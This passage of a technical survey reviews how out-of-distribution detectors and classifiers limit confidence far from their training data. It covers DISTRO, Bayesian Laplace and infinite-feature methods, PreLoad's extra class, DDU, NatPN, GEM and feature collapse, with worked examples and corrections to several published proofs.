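The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) presents GOOD and ProoD as answers to the lack of formal guarantees in adversarially trained detectors. The most direct successor, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's discriminator and changes the classifier. Franco, Korth and colleagues introduce it in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023). DISTRO adds noise to each image, then removes it with a single step of a diffusion model before passing the image to the classifier. This is meant to remove an attacker's changes along with the noise.

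On CIFAR-10, DISTRO raised the adversarial AUC, averaged over several foreign datasets, from 0.642 to 0.832. It also protected genuine images, which ProoD does not, raising accuracy under changes of up to 2/255 from 2.7% to 73.3%. The guaranteed AUC for pixel changes barely changed, from 0.596 to 0.595, because the discriminator was the same. When Franco and colleagues retrained the methods with one architecture and a smaller outlier set, the gain in adversarial AUC shrank to 0.07. They also note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, so a better attack might reduce the gain further.

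They propose a second kind of certificate, which applies to any classifier. Randomised smoothing averages the classifier's predictions over many copies of an image with Gaussian noise of width σ. Franco and colleagues prove that the smoothed confidence can change by at most about 0.8/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. From this they derive a bound for images whose smoothed confidence p is above one half. Within a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, confidence is at most

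p + 0.8·Φ⁻¹(p).

This limit is 0.80 for p = 0.6 but 1.12 for p = 0.7, and a limit above 1 rules nothing out. The bound is therefore useful only when p is between 0.5 and about 0.66. A foreign image that the classifier handles well has a p below 0.5 and gets no certificate. Franco and colleagues give such images a score of 0, although the confidence of a ten-class classifier can't be below 0.1. So, unlike ProoD's, the resulting "guaranteed" AUCs, such as 0.890 for DISTRO, are not lower bounds on the worst case.

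The underlying limit on the rate of change holds for every image, and it gives a usable certificate at a fixed radius. With σ = 0.12, an image with a smoothed confidence of 0.1 stays below 0.30 within a distance of 0.03. But changing all 3,072 pixel values by 0.01 moves an image a distance of 0.55, and over that distance the limit allows any confidence. More noise would help, but *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) describes how too much noise hides the defects that a detector of manufacturing defects is meant to find.

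### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly moved away from certifying confidence in a ball around an image. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, to decide when a classifier should abstain. Its test measures how far an input is from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation, then compares that distance with those expected among training examples. The formal analysis describes the training data, but the evidence that the test catches altered images is experimental. The paper describes certified behaviour as a long-term goal.

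*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) also relies on experiments. Its detector, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an input, takes the median of their scores and gives a bonus to high scores that vary little between copies. ROSS works with already trained networks and needs no outliers.

Under changes of up to 8/255, the AUC of plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.038 on average. ROSS raised it to 0.527, and its best version, built on a different score, reached 0.588. The best version of PRO, a detector from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), reached 0.196. In these tests the attack followed the gradient of the underlying score instead of ROSS's smoothed one, so the figures may overstate ROSS's robustness. For changes of the same size, ProoD's proven AUCs on CIFAR-10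 were between 0.30 and 0.50, on a partly different set of foreign images.

Another approach certifies whole regions of the input space at once. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) works backwards from a network's output to the set of inputs that produce it. Kotha and colleagues had earlier enclosed the set of inputs that a network accepts as familiar, so that everything outside the enclosure is certain to be rejected. The newer tool, PREMAP2, also finds a region inside the set where acceptance is certain. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, PREMAP2 took 2.9 seconds to compute an enclosure about 1.1 times the size of the true set. A region certified this way can cover inputs at any distance from the data within the chosen domain, without picking balls in advance. But the inputs in this demonstration had only two dimensions, while a CIFAR-10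 photograph has 3,072.

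## Bayesian averaging and an added class

CCU and ProoD both need a separate model of which inputs are familiar, but two other approaches do not. In a ReLU network, the gaps between class scores can grow in proportion to distance from the training data, so keeping confidence low requires another quantity that grows at least as fast. Bayesian methods use the uncertainty in the scores, and PreLoad, a method from Rashid and colleagues, uses the score of an extra class.

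### How averaging lowers confidence

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight. A Bayesian network instead has a probability distribution over the weights, and its prediction is the average over networks drawn from that distribution. When those networks predict different classes, the averaged prediction is less confident than the individual networks are on average.

With two classes, a network needs only one score f. The probability of the first class is sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), and that of the second is the remainder. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution, f is also roughly Gaussian at any given input, with some mean m and variance v. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation for the confidence of the averaged prediction:

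conf ≈ sigmoid( |m| / √(1 + πv/8) ).

A larger variance shrinks the score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. The sign of m stays the same, so the predicted class does too.

Far out along a ray, the input stays in one affine region and the mean m of f grows linearly. Small differences in the weights change the slope of f, so its standard deviation also grows linearly. Suppose that at distance t the mean is 2t and the variance is 0.5t². The fraction in the formula then approaches 2/√(0.5π/8) = 4.51, and confidence approaches 98.9%. The exact average is higher, about 99.8%, because at large t that share of the sampled networks assigns the first class a probability near 1, and almost all the others assign it a probability near 0.

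Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this limit is always below 1 for two-class ReLU networks under the approximation, provided the distribution has some spread in every direction. Spreading out only the last layer's weights is enough. Let μ be the mean of those weights and s the smallest variance they have in any direction. Then the limit is at most

sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(πs/8) ).

The bound holds near the training data as well as far from it, which makes it less informative about distant inputs. If h is the vector of last-layer inputs, |m| is at most ‖μ‖·‖h‖ and v is at least s·‖h‖², so the length of h cancels at any distance. If the classifier is 95% confident on even one training image, the bound must be at least 95%, so it can't guarantee lower confidence far from the data, even though the actual confidence there may be much lower.

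Kristiadi and colleagues get the distribution from a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network. The Gaussian has little variance in directions where the loss curves sharply and more in flat directions. Fitting it for the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds. The variance also depends on a setting called the prior variance, and raising this setting lowers confidence on genuine images as well as on other inputs. They chose its value by rewarding correct predictions on genuine images and predictions spread evenly across the classes on uniform noise.

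### Variance that grows with the cube of distance

A follow-up paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attributes the remaining confidence to the finite number of hidden units. Far enough along a ray, no more units switch on, so no new source of uncertainty appears. The paper therefore adds infinitely many ReLU units with random weights, spaced so that more of them switch on as the input moves outwards.

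In one dimension, a unit that switches on at c contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)² at a point x beyond it. Adding up the units between 0 and x gives

∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3.

With N input values, the extra variance of each class score is

k(x) = (s²/3N) · (|x_1|³ + … + |x_N|³),

where s² now sets the overall scale. Nobody has to simulate or train the units, because this formula replaces them. Their average contribution to every score is zero, so the network's mean scores stay the same. Kristiadi and colleagues first centre and rescale the inputs so that the training data lie near the origin, where k is small.

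The mean score still grows in proportion to distance, but the score's standard deviation now grows as distance to the power 1.5. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation therefore shrinks towards zero, and the prediction becomes uniform. The theorem covers any number of classes and every ray from the origin, but it again relies on approximations for the averaged prediction.

The argument can also be extended beyond the theorem to the distance limit, in which confidence tends to 1/K however an input moves away from the data. This is because a ReLU network's scores grow at most linearly in every direction, while k(x) is always at least a fixed multiple of ‖x‖³. A uniform limit therefore requires some record of where the data are, here just the centre and scale of the training inputs, but not a density model.

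The table continues the two-class example with a mean score of 2t.

| Distance t | Fixed weights | Variance 0.5t² | Variance 0.5t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| 10 | >99.99% | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| 100 | >99.99% | 98.9% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | >99.99% | 98.9% | 51.1% |

With cubic variance, confidence first rises to 92.4% near t = 2.2 and then falls. Its excess over 50% shrinks as 1/√t, so reducing the excess to a tenth takes a hundred times the distance. Confidence reaches 51% at a distance of about 12,700 and 50.1% at about 1.27 million. In the idealised pair of Gaussians for photographs, the bound on confidence fell from 99% to 11% within a sixth of a width. Both methods have a uniform limit, but that limit does not determine how fast confidence falls.

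Within the range of valid images, the cubic term may have almost no effect. When Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the method on only CIFAR-10 images, s² for the pixels was 0.0036. If pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, no valid pixel is more than two standard deviations from the mean, so k(x) is at most 0.0036 × 8/3, or about 0.01. They therefore add the same kind of variance at each hidden layer, where an unfamiliar picture may lie far from the training images even though its pixels don't.

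### Bayesian networks on distant noise

In the earlier paper, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by 2,000, which makes the average pixel a thousand times as bright as white. The table gives the mean confidence on these inputs. The last column shows the results with a Laplace approximation for the weights of every layer.

| Task | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian in all layers |
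|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The theorem covers only two classes, and these results show that low confidence far from the training data does not reliably extend to tasks with more. On MNIST, the last-layer version was as overconfident as the ordinary network. On two-class versions of the same tasks, its confidence on noise multiplied by 100 was between 50.6% and 67.5%. But it was also less confident on real images. For the two MNIST digits that networks confuse most, confidence on test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%.

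Adding the cubic variance to an all-layer network reduced its confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 from 64.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN. Both are well above the 10% in the theorem, probably because each prediction averaged only ten sampled networks. If each of ten networks is certain of a class picked at random from ten, the most common class gets 27.5% of the predictions on average. More samples should then bring confidence closer to 10%.

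On more realistic inputs, Kristiadi and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of genuine images and averaged the results over five foreign datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the task, an ordinary network accepted 38.9% of foreign images, a Bayesian last layer 29.8%, and the version with added variance 24.2%. Accuracy stayed at 94.3%, but the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.8% to 12.5% when they tuned the added variance on noise images as well as genuine ones. Tuning it on genuine images alone kept the error at 3.6% but left 29.6% of foreign images accepted, so nearly all of the improvement over the Bayesian last layer came from the tuning that worsened calibration.

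### An extra score that grows faster

An extra "none of these" output doesn't by itself fix a classifier's behaviour far from the training data. If the extra score is another affine function of the last hidden layer, the ReLU theorem applies to all K + 1 scores, and far enough along a given ray, the score with the largest slope is the highest.

PreLoad, short for "Producing Larger Logits away from Data", makes the extra score quadratic. Let h_1, …, h_n be the network's features, meaning the values that feed the last layer. The K ordinary scores are weighted sums of these features plus an offset, and the extra score is

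w_1·h_1² + … + w_n·h_n² + b, with every w_j positive.

When the features are large enough, their squares outgrow any weighted sum of the features. Rashid and colleagues train the ordinary classes as usual and the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. The classifier flags an input when the extra class has the highest score.

Suppose the only feature equals t, the class score is 2t, and the extra score is 0.1t². At t = 10, the class score is 10 higher than the extra score, so the class has a probability of 99.995%. The scores are equal at t = 20, and at t = 25 the class's probability is about four in a million. The switch is nearly as abrupt as in a Gaussian mixture, but its position depends on the learned weights and on how fast the features grow.

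PreLoad's first theorem holds for any network that produces features, including one that isn't piecewise affine. It states that the probability of an ordinary class never tends to 1 along a ray. The published proof compares two infinite limits without comparing their rates of growth, but completing the square closes that gap. If class c has weights u_j and offset b_c, its lead over the extra class is at most

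b_c − b + u_1²/(4w_1) + … + u_n²/(4w_n)

at every input. Like the Bayesian bound, this one applies to the training images too, so it has to leave room for high confidence there. With 100 features, weights u_j of 0.5 and w_j of 0.1, and equal offsets, the lead can reach 62.5, and the resulting bound on confidence is within 10⁻²⁷ of 1.

The theorem for ReLU networks is stronger. Along almost every ray, the extra class eventually has the highest probability, and the proof shows that this probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region, where the features are h = Vx + a. The proof also assumes, without proving it, that the features grow without limit along the ray. This holds if V is nonzero, because Vx is then nonzero for almost every x. With two or more features, the row condition ensures that V is nonzero, so the theorem is correct as stated.

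The condition often fails. If the features come directly from a ReLU layer, each inactive unit gives V a row of zeros, and two such rows are enough to violate the condition. But the conclusion still holds as long as at least one feature keeps growing, which is similar to what ProoD's discriminator requires.

If every feature stops changing, the extra class may get a lower probability than an ordinary class. For example, the features max(0, 1 − x) and max(0, 2 − x) are both zero for every x above 2, so only the offsets determine the class probabilities there. If the offsets are 3 and 0 for the ordinary classes and 0 for the extra class, the first class keeps a probability of 90.9% however large x becomes. Training on outliers makes this less likely, but the architecture still allows it.

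PreLoad also depends on users keeping the extra class. If they drop it and rescale the other K probabilities to sum to 1, they get the ordinary softmax back, along with its overconfidence.

### What the extra class contributes in practice

Rashid and colleagues compared PreLoad with outlier exposure, an affine extra class, and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which fits a Gaussian mixture to an ordinary network's features. The table shows the percentage of foreign images each method accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine ones. They produced the distant noise by multiplying uniform noise by 10,000. The averages cover six foreign datasets, two of which are noise within the normal pixel range.

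| Task | Foreign images | Ordinary | DDU | Outlier exposure | Affine extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distant noise | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six | 51.1 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.8 | 71.0 | 33.4 | 26.5 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2 | 92.8 | 80.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
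| FashionMNIST | Average of six | 70.6 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 74.8 | 0.6 | 65.4 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| MNIST | Average of six | 10.9 | 47.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

On distant noise, PreLoad and DDU accepted no inputs, on this task or the others. The result for the affine extra class averages five training runs and has a standard error of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would give. So an ordinary extra class may well reject distant noise, but this depends on chance in training.

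Squaring the features made little difference on realistic images. PreLoad and the affine extra class are within two points of each other in most rows, and the affine version did better on MNIST. Most of PreLoad's advantage over outlier exposure therefore seems to come from the extra class itself. The comparison with DDU is uneven because DDU was trained without outliers, yet DDU was clearly better at telling clothing from handwritten digits. None of the methods improved on the ordinary network when CIFAR-100 was the task and CIFAR-10 photographs were the outliers.

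Users can also add PreLoad to a trained network and fine-tune it briefly. This kept the perfect score on distant noise, but the average acceptance rate rose to 12.0% on CIFAR-10 and 39.5% on CIFAR-100.

### Bounded scores in networks with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation also keeps confidence from tending to 1 because it bounds the scores, but the bound can be very loose. Before any learned rescaling, it gives the vector of n features a length of √n, whatever the size of the input. If it comes just before the last layer, two class scores can differ by at most √n times the length of the difference between their weight vectors, apart from offsets. With 512 features and a difference of length 1, this bound is 22.6, which still allows a two-class confidence within about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

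The scores also need not move closer together as the input moves away from the training data. Suppose the features before normalisation are αu + d along a ray, where u and d are fixed vectors. As α grows, the direction of αu + d approaches that of u, so the normalised features approach the values they would have for u alone. Confidence therefore approaches a level that depends on the direction of the ray and could be anywhere between 1/K and the bound.

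Layer normalisation also removes the growth that PreLoad relies on. If the feature vector has a fixed length, the sum of its squared entries is fixed too, so the extra class's score can't exceed a constant. PreLoad's general theorem still holds, but the extra class then scores highest on distant inputs only if training has made it do so.

### A case where distance is measured in years

In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict how severe a patient's disease is from a brain scan and its date. The scans' pixel values can't move far from the training data, but their dates move steadily beyond the training period, and a patient may return for another scan many years later.

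The ReLU theorem extends to this case much as it does in Ulmer's argument about a single growing feature. Hoffmann and Klein's stated condition is slightly too weak because two scores can have different rows in V but the same slope in time, though this will almost never happen in a trained network.

A simulation shows how soon the problem can appear. Hoffmann and Klein trained a network on artificial scans covering about 15 months and tested it on scans dated up to four and a half years outside that period. Accuracy on the ten disease levels fell from 78% to 14%. The calibration error was 0.64 for the ordinary network and 0.39 with a Bayesian last layer. In a plotted example within this range, the ordinary network put nearly all its probability on one level, while the Bayesian one spread it more evenly. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the calibration error, so it was at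 most 78% for the ordinary network and 53% for the Bayesian one. Confidence had therefore not reached its limit on every patient and date, but it was already far too high for predictions that were only 14% accurate.

The training data for the experiment on real patients were scans from 2005 to 2008, covering three stages of disease. The test data were later scans of participants in the original study. The table gives the calibration errors. The personalised network adapts its last layer to each patient's earlier scans and scores.

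| Model | 2005–2008 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary network, Bayesian last layer | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Personalised network | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Personalised network, Bayesian last layer | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Using a patient's history reduced the error more than Bayesian averaging did, and it also improved the predictions. In 2016–2022, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and here weights each stage equally, was 6% for the ordinary network and 27% for the personalised one. Averaging over the last layer barely changed either score. The evidence is thin because the two later periods contain 92 and 11 scans. These scans also needed extra processing to match the older ones, so some of the error may come from changes in the images rather than the passage of time.

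## Density models over learned features

Gaussian mixtures over pixels describe photographs poorly, and CCU's pixel distance gives great weight to detail too faint to see. Several methods therefore fit the density to a network's features, the values in one of its last hidden layers. A ResNet18 turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features. Training tends to cluster these features by class, so one Gaussian per class is a plausible model.

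### What softmax leaves out

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how such Gaussians relate to an ordinary last layer. Suppose that the K classes are equally common and that the features h of class k have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of class k's density is

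−½·(h − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_k) = −½·hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½·μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k.

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the features plus an offset, as in the scores of an ordinary last layer. A network can therefore get every class probability right under this model without retaining the first term, the only one that grows with the square of the distance.

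This is why the two bell curves in the discussion of compact abating probability gave near-certainty at x = 10, although both were close to zero there. Fitting a density to the features recovers the missing information.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of the same name (DDU), which rejected all the distant noise in the PreLoad experiments. DDU has four steps.

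1. Train a classifier as usual, but with residual connections and a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input.
2. Run the training set through the network once. For each class, record its share π_k of the images and the mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k of its features.
3. For a new input with features h, compute the density q(h) = π_1·N(h; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_K·N(h; μ_K, Σ_K), where N is the Gaussian density.
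4. Flag the input if q(h) is below a threshold set from the training data. Otherwise, use the softmax output.

The method needs no outliers. It also doesn't need expectation-maximisation, because the labels already assign each training image to a component. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax for the class probabilities because a mixture with one component per class generally can't be optimal for both those probabilities and the density.

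Unlike CCU, DDU does not change the softmax output. An input it flags can still have a confidence of 99.9%, so anyone who reads the probabilities without checking the density gets no protection.

### The Natural Posterior Network

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) designed the Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) for several kinds of prediction, including classification. In NatPN, the density can change the prediction.

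An encoder, which can be any network, first reduces the input x to a short vector z of between 4 and 32 features. A linear layer and a softmax turn z into class probabilities p_k(x). Meanwhile, a normalizing flow gives the density of z, and NatPN multiplies this by a constant N to get the evidence n(x). One can read n(x) as the number of imaginary labelled examples that support the prediction. NatPN then adds K more imaginary examples, one for each class:

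q_k(x) = [n(x)·p_k(x) + 1] / [n(x) + K].

This is CCU's weighted average with w(x) = n(x)/(n(x) + K), so confidence is close to 1/K when the evidence is far below K. In effect, NatPN compares the in-distribution density with a constant instead of an out-distribution density. Because a constant doesn't decay, NatPN needs no rule about widths.

The constant N matters because densities in many dimensions are tiny. A standard Gaussian over 16 features has a peak density of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Without rescaling, the K imaginary examples would outweigh the evidence everywhere. One value of N that Charpentier and colleagues tried, (4π)⁸ for 16 features, raises the evidence at that peak to 256.

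The model's parts are trained together, without outliers, using a loss that rewards correct predictions and penalises unnecessary certainty. Because the flow's density must integrate to 1, raising the evidence around the training features lowers it elsewhere.

### The theorem on vanishing evidence

The theorem covers ReLU encoders, for which z = Vx + a in each of finitely many regions. It assumes that the rows of V are linearly independent in every region and that the density of z has bounded derivatives. Then, for almost every x, the density at αx tends to zero as α goes to infinity. The evidence also tends to zero, and every class probability tends to 1/K. Among the five promises, this is a ray limit, and it gives no finite distance beyond which confidence is guaranteed to be low.

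The first half of the proof follows Hein's argument. Beyond some α, the ray stays in one region, where z = α·Vx + a. For almost every x, Vx is nonzero, so z goes to infinity in a straight line.

The proof must still show that the density approaches zero along that line. Charpentier and colleagues assume that its integral along the line is finite because its total integral is 1. With two or more features, the integral along the line can be infinite, since a density can have a narrowing ridge that contains little probability but has an infinite integral along its crest. The bounded derivatives fix the argument. If the density exceeded some ε at points farther and farther out, it would exceed ε/2 throughout a ball of fixed size around each one. Infinitely many separate balls would then contain infinite probability, which is impossible.

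The condition on the rows is stronger than necessary, because the proof only needs V to be nonzero. Charpentier and colleagues also write that independent rows leave no direction in which an input can change without changing z, which is false when there are fewer features than input values. With 3,072 pixel values and 16 features, at least 3,056 independent directions leave z unchanged. The set of all such directions has zero volume, so the words "almost every" exclude it.

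In the experiments, NatPN did best on inputs like those the theorem covers. Charpentier and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images whose pixel values had not been rescaled to between 0 and 1. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike the AUC, also depends on the share of foreign images. NatPN scored 0.949, an ensemble of ordinary networks 0.892 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.497. On images of house numbers, however, NatPN scored 0.778 and the ensemble 0.825.

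### What Gaussian energy scoring guarantees

Morteza and Li's own detector, GEM, scores an input by

log [ exp(−d_1²/2) + … + exp(−d_K²/2) ],

where d_k is the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the mean of class k. Under their Gaussian model, this equals the log-density plus a constant. With CIFAR-100 as the task and a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images, GEM accepted 57.0% of foreign ones, compared with 80.4% for softmax confidence. Using only the distance to the nearest class mean gave the same 57.0%, so the exact density made no practical difference.

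The guarantee needs a further assumption, that foreign features are also Gaussian, with the same covariance Σ around a centre of their own. Let a_k be half the Mahalanobis distance from that centre to μ_k. Morteza and Li prove that class k contributes, on average over foreign inputs, at most

P(features lie at least a_k from the foreign centre) + exp(−a_k²/2)

to the sum inside the logarithm. Features that stay within a_k of their own centre are at least a_k from μ_k, which gives the second term. The first covers all the others, whose contribution can't exceed 1.

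With 512 features, a typical sample lies about 22.6 from its own centre. The first term is therefore close to 1, and the bound empty, unless the two centres are more than about 45 apart. The bound isn't really needed, because the same assumptions give the exact average, 2^(−m/2)·exp(−a_k²) for m features. (A corollary in the paper uses the full distance in place of a_k and is false. With one feature and centres 3 apart, the average is 0.075 and the corollary's limit is 0.014.)

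The theorem describes an average and doesn't limit the score of any single input. It also assumes that inputs far from the training data have unfamiliar features.

### An encoder that discards a coordinate

That last assumption can fail completely. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, with class A centred at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0), each with width 1 in both directions. The second coordinate carries no information about the class, so an encoder that outputs only z = x₁ loses nothing on the task. If the classes are equally common, the feature density has two equal peaks of width 1, at 0 and 4. The table applies NatPN's formula with N = 100.

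| Input | Distance from centre of A | Feature z | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 95.4% |
| (−6, 0) | 6 | −6 | 0.0000003 | 50.0% |
| (0, 1,000) | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 95.4% |

The classifier treats (0, 1,000) exactly like the centre of class A because both have a feature value of 0. Its confidence is close to 50% wherever the feature is far from both 0 and 4, but this guarantee doesn't apply to inputs whose feature is 0.

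NatPN's theorem also holds here, because every ray from the origin moves the feature to infinity except those that point straight up or down. But on a ray that leans left by one part in a thousand, the feature reaches −6 only after 6,000 units. The distance limit still fails, because every point in a broad vertical strip around the data has familiar features, however high it lies.

This problem is called feature collapse. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) write that classifiers can learn to discard much of their input because doing so may improve performance on the training distribution. Charpentier and colleagues concede that NatPN would probably fail to detect a change of colour if its task were to recognise shapes.

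A more cautious output layer does not help if the encoder has already lost the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from the training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates this on a two-dimensional toy dataset with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points. When the Gaussian process was combined with an ordinary feed-forward encoder, the resulting model was certain even far from the data.

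### Encoders that preserve distance

The usual remedy is to restrict the encoder f so that, for all inputs x and y,

a·‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b·‖x − y‖,

with a above zero. A map with this property is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound would turn a feature density into a guarantee about inputs. An input at distance D from the training data would have features at least a·D from every training feature. If each class mean lies within s of some training feature, the new features would also be at least a·D − s from every mean, and the Gaussian density there has a known limit. With NatPN's formula, this would give a distance threshold.

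The upper bound is useful for ball certificates. If an image changes by at most R, its features change by at most b·R, so CCU's calculation for a ball can also be done in feature space.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) uses spectral normalisation and residual connections to limit how much a layer can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weights so that they can't stretch any vector by more than a chosen factor c. A residual connection adds the layer's input x to its output g(x), giving x + g(x). If g stretches differences by at most c, and c is below 1, then by the triangle inequality the distance between two outputs x + g(x) is at least a = 1 − c times and at most b = 1 + c times the distance between the inputs.

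In the two-dimensional example, such a layer with c = 0.9 could shrink the second coordinate to a tenth of its size but not remove it. A Gaussian fitted to the shrunken features would be ten times narrower in that direction, so the input (0, 1,000) would still lie 1,000 widths from the centre of class A.

Real networks satisfy these conditions only loosely. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty software, calls DDU's feature map "approximately bi-Lipschitz". In their experiments on digits, Mukhoti and colleagues set c to 3, which allows g(x) = −x, so a residual layer can output zero for every input. Even with c = 0.9, ten residual layers give bounds of a = 10⁻¹⁰ and b = 613. Batch normalisation can add further stretching, and *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* applies the same limit to it.

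A more basic obstacle is that the encoder maps 3,072 pixel values to only 512 features. In each region where the encoder is affine, at least 2,560 independent directions leave the features unchanged, so no positive a can hold for all pairs of inputs. Where an ordinary ResNet shrinks an image, its skip connection uses only one pixel in each block of four. Mukhoti and colleagues reduce this loss by averaging the four pixels instead, though the averaging still removes patterns that leave the average unchanged.

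A guarantee far from the data only needs distant inputs to have unfamiliar features, which is a weaker condition than a positive a for all pairs of inputs. For example, an encoder with the single feature |x₁| + |x₂| gives many different inputs the same value, but that value still grows as inputs move away from the origin in any direction. Spectral normalisation doesn't enforce the weaker condition either.

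Postels and colleagues question which distance an encoder should preserve. Spectral normalisation works with Euclidean distance, which is a poor way to tell uniform noise from photographs. An encoder that preserved this distance perfectly would give its features the same weaknesses as pixel distance.

### Does the constraint help?

Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU with and without spectral normalisation. The table gives AUCs for a wide residual network, averaged over 25 runs. The softmax column uses the entropy of an ordinary network's output.

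| Task | Foreign images | Softmax | Density, unconstrained | Density, constrained | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

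On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over softmax on the two sets of photographs came from the density alone. The constraint mattered most for CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, where the unconstrained density did worse than softmax, and it made no difference for CIFAR-100 against house numbers. In VGG-16, a network without residual connections, spectral normalisation changed the density's AUC by less than 0.005 in every test. This fits the theory, which requires both residual connections and spectral normalisation.

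The advantage over softmax may not be reliable. When Rashid and colleagues compared models trained on CIFAR-10, DDU accepted more CIFAR-100 images than an ordinary network did.

Postels and colleagues compared DDU and similar methods on image classification and on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of a street scene. The methods detected images unlike the training data well, but their uncertainty estimates were poor predictors of the network's error rate as images became more corrupted or driving conditions changed. Some ways of regularising the features were only weakly related to either result. Constraining the features can therefore help with detection, but the experiments don't show that it works by preserving distance.

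### Newer encoders and statistical certificates

Taking features from a different network is one way to avoid features that have dropped everything irrelevant to the task. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) presents Embedding Density, which accepts an ImageNet classifier's prediction only if enough training images lie within a tuned distance of the new image in a separate encoder's feature space. The method counts these neighbours instead of fitting a density.

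DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without labels, was the best encoder for most classifiers. Kazanskii and Kasianov measured how much accuracy rose as the method rejected more images, as a share of the largest possible rise. For a classifier with 69.6% accuracy, the share was 0.45 with a DINOv2 encoder and 0.19 with a small encoder trained on ImageNet labels. These tests used new photographs of known classes, so they measure how well the method rejects misclassified images, not whether it recognises objects from unknown classes.

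The method also lacks a limit like NatPN's because its cosine distance compares only the directions of feature vectors. Far along a ray, a ReLU encoder's features usually keep growing while their direction approaches a fixed one. If that direction is close to those of enough training images' features, the method accepts inputs arbitrarily far along the ray.

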